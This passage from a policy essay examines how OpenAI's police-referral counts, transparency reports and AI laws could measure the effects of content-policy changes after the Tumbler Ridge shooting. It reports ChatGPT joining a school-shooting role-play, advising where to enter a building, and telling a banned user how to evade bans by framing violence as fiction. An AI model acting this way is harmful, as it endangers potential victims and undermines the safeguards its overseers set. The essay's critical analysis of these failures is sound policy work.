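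OpenAI has said that it would refer Van Rootselaar's account under its new criteria, though it didn't do so in 2025. It could also apply both the old and new criteria to a random sample of recent cases. If, for example, the old criteria would have produced 10 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 instead of 200, readers would know that most of the rise came from the change in criteria. Staff used about ten real cases at the summer 2025 meeting to decide what the criteria should be, and those cases provide a small sample of this kind.

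Those cases show how hard it is to decide when to report a user. OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. It didn't report a teenager in Texas who had role-played shooting his classmates for hours and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. ChatGPT joined the role-play and advised him where to enter the building. As far as OpenAI's employees know, he hasn't hurt anyone. A count of referrals would include only the first case, although the second shows more clearly that ChatGPT was giving answers it shouldn't have.

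A referral count is poor evidence about a looser content policy, even when the referral criteria stay the same, because it depends on what users reveal and what reviewers decide and doesn't record whether the model helped. According to Narcity, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom. If that's accurate, the model failed, but a referral would have recorded only that the user was dangerous.

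The count also leaves out people who are a danger only to themselves. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes referrals as a response to a risk of harm to others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier statement that the company wasn't referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and Rijo notes that it supports this with links to two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies it, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's questions without ChatGPT's replies. The police held him for 54 days, until 13 August, so they must have arrested him around 20 June, too early for his case to be one of the 200 from the third quarter.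 The other story is about cyberstalking in Florida. Both referrals may have protected someone, but two cases don't show how often referrals protect people.

### Requests from the police

The regular police figures that OpenAI publishes run in the other direction. They count how often governments asked OpenAI for users' data, not how often it approached them. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 and its transparency page give these totals:

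| Requests received | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than content, such as account details | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

Requests of each type roughly doubled or tripled. Requests don't measure crime any better than referrals do, because police forces learned from the news about Tumbler Ridge that a suspect's chats might be worth asking for. OpenAI's referrals may also lead to requests when investigators follow them up.

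But these figures include outcomes. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content and one of the 10 emergency requests. It could similarly report how many of its referrals police followed up, how many led to charges and how many turned out to be mistakes. It would depend on the police for some of this information, and many forces might not provide it.

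### The Community Safety Report

OpenAI gave the figure of 200 in a post on 30 October 2026 that also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* confirms that the first report is due in early 2027. It will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says the report will explain how it detects and responds to violence and other threats to community safety, and how well its safeguards work. The report will also include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data to support these findings".

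OpenAI hasn't said which data those are. Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, banned accounts, the number of chats it ends automatically or the error rate of its age prediction. It also hasn't promised to restate the 2025 referrals under the new criteria. Without that, the first two reports could be compared with each other but not with earlier years. A half-yearly report could therefore meet all of OpenAI's commitments without including any of the figures needed to test the effect of loosening a policy.

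The first report will also cover time before and after a change in ChatGPT's safeguards. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI announced in the same post. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence. It will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems even when there is no sign of violent intent.

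These safeguards were due to start some weeks after 30 October, so a single total for July to December would mix nearly five months under the old rules with little more than a month under the new ones. Monthly figures would avoid this. They would also help with a second problem. A chat that ends early gives a user less time to reveal a plan, so referrals could fall because OpenAI sees less, even if just as many users are dangerous.

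The new limits tighten the policy, and the report should cover their drawbacks too. A teenager who asks how a burglar alarm works for a school project may get no useful answer, and neither may a historian who needs to know how an attacker got his weapons. If the first Community Safety Report included the share of harmless requests that ChatGPT refused before and after the change, readers could see how much the limits affected harmless use. The figures would also provide a baseline in case OpenAI loosened the limits later.

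### What the law compels

OpenAI can choose what to put in a voluntary report. Several laws leave companies less choice, but most of them concern disasters rather than everyday content.

| Law | What it requires | Data on ordinary content policy? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Reports on content moderation, with risk assessments and research access for the largest services | Yes, but mostly counts of decisions |
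| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents to regulators | Some, though the reports needn't be public |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents | Very little |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Very little |
| Illinois's audit requirement, from 2028 | Audits of developers | Depends on what the auditors check |

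The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the data a test needs. It requires online services to publish, at least once a year, how many pieces of content they acted on and why, how many users complained, and how accurate their automated moderation is. The largest platforms must report twice a year. OpenAI has published reports under the Act for 2024 and 2025.

The Act requires companies to report counts of their own decisions, not how common abuse is, so a looser rule can lower the number of removals whether users see more abuse or less. The Act also fits chatbots poorly, because lawmakers wrote it mainly for services that carry what other people post. AI Forensics pointed out that it covers Grok on X but not Grok's own app.

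Two of its duties for the largest platforms could help more. These platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact, and they must give approved researchers access to data for studying such risks. X's button for editing photos seems to have needed an assessment. If X made one, it would be useful evidence of what the company expected to happen, but it would not measure harm.

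The EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps choose job applicants, will have to do the same once the Act's rules for those systems apply. A single death can count as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly, so a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could qualify.

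But the company first has to decide that its system contributed to the death, which is what the Raine family and OpenAI disagree about. A company that disputes every such case could report none while a more cautious one reports dozens, so the number of reports would measure how each company reads the law. Regulators also don't have to publish the reports, so researchers may not be able to check what regulators learn from them.

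California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This definition excludes a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, a suicide, and a million photos altered to undress people. OpenAI has called for the law to also require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, but that would not extend the law to ordinary content.

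SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework for catastrophic risk to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This rule is worth copying for content policies, because it would produce the dated log that every test of a loosening needs and would cost companies little. For content policies, SB 53 currently requires developers to publish only a short list of general restrictions on use when they release a new model.

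New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could be more useful, because auditors can look at records that a company won't publish. But if they only check whether a developer has followed its own plan for catastrophic risks, they will have no reason to ask how often its chatbot writes threats.

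No law in Canada required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. Global News notes that Canadian privacy law doesn't oblige private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants one national threshold for all companies because he doesn't trust them to set their own. A common threshold would also make referral counts more comparable. If OpenAI and Google had to report the same kinds of case, a difference between their counts would no longer reflect their choice of criteria, although it could still reflect how hard each company looked.

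### Reasons for withholding data

Companies' strongest reason for withholding data is privacy, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else. At the summer 2025 meeting, OpenAI's lawyers argued for protecting users' privacy. The company also warned of the distress to a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced. Staff who wanted more referrals to police thought the company was putting privacy ahead of public safety.

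The disputes over Tumbler Ridge show how broadly a company can apply the argument. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wouldn't give the chats to British Columbia's government, which is suing the company. The province's privacy commissioner then ordered OpenAI to produce information about its policies and practices and about ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI asked a court to review that order too, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI may have sound legal objections, but a privacy regulator is the body best placed to handle such records carefully, and a company's written policies contain no one's private information. *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* (Global News) reports that the company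 has since lost an attempt to keep the chats themselves secret.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding totals. Publishing the number of banned accounts, or the share of sampled answers that broke a rule, doesn't identify anyone if the groups are large. If a group is small, such as a country with only two or three referrals, a company could publish a range or combine several countries.

A company might also withhold data because the data could help attackers. If OpenAI published the exact score at which its software flags a conversation, people would learn to stay just below it. Researchers accept this argument for their own work, and RefusalBench kept its most dangerous prompts private. The argument justifies hiding thresholds and prompts, but rarely a count of how many accounts crossed the threshold last year. Secrecy may not have achieved much in Van Rootselaar's case. Mother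 Jones reported that ChatGPT itself told her how to avoid another ban, by presenting violent scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places.

Companies also worry about misleading comparisons, and the headlines about OpenAI's reports of child abuse material show why. The firm that refers the most users to the police may also appear to have the most dangerous ones. Publishing less doesn't help, because readers will compare whatever numbers they have. Someone who knows only that referrals went from about 30 a year to 200 a quarter will probably conclude that ChatGPT's users have become far more violent. Publishing the number of accounts reviewed, the referral criteria and the date those criteria changed would correct that impression.

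The first company to publish such figures would still be the only one to get bad press for them, and rivals that published nothing would look safer. Managers who believe in openness may therefore wait for another company to go first. A law requiring every large developer to publish the same figures on the same day would remove this disadvantage.
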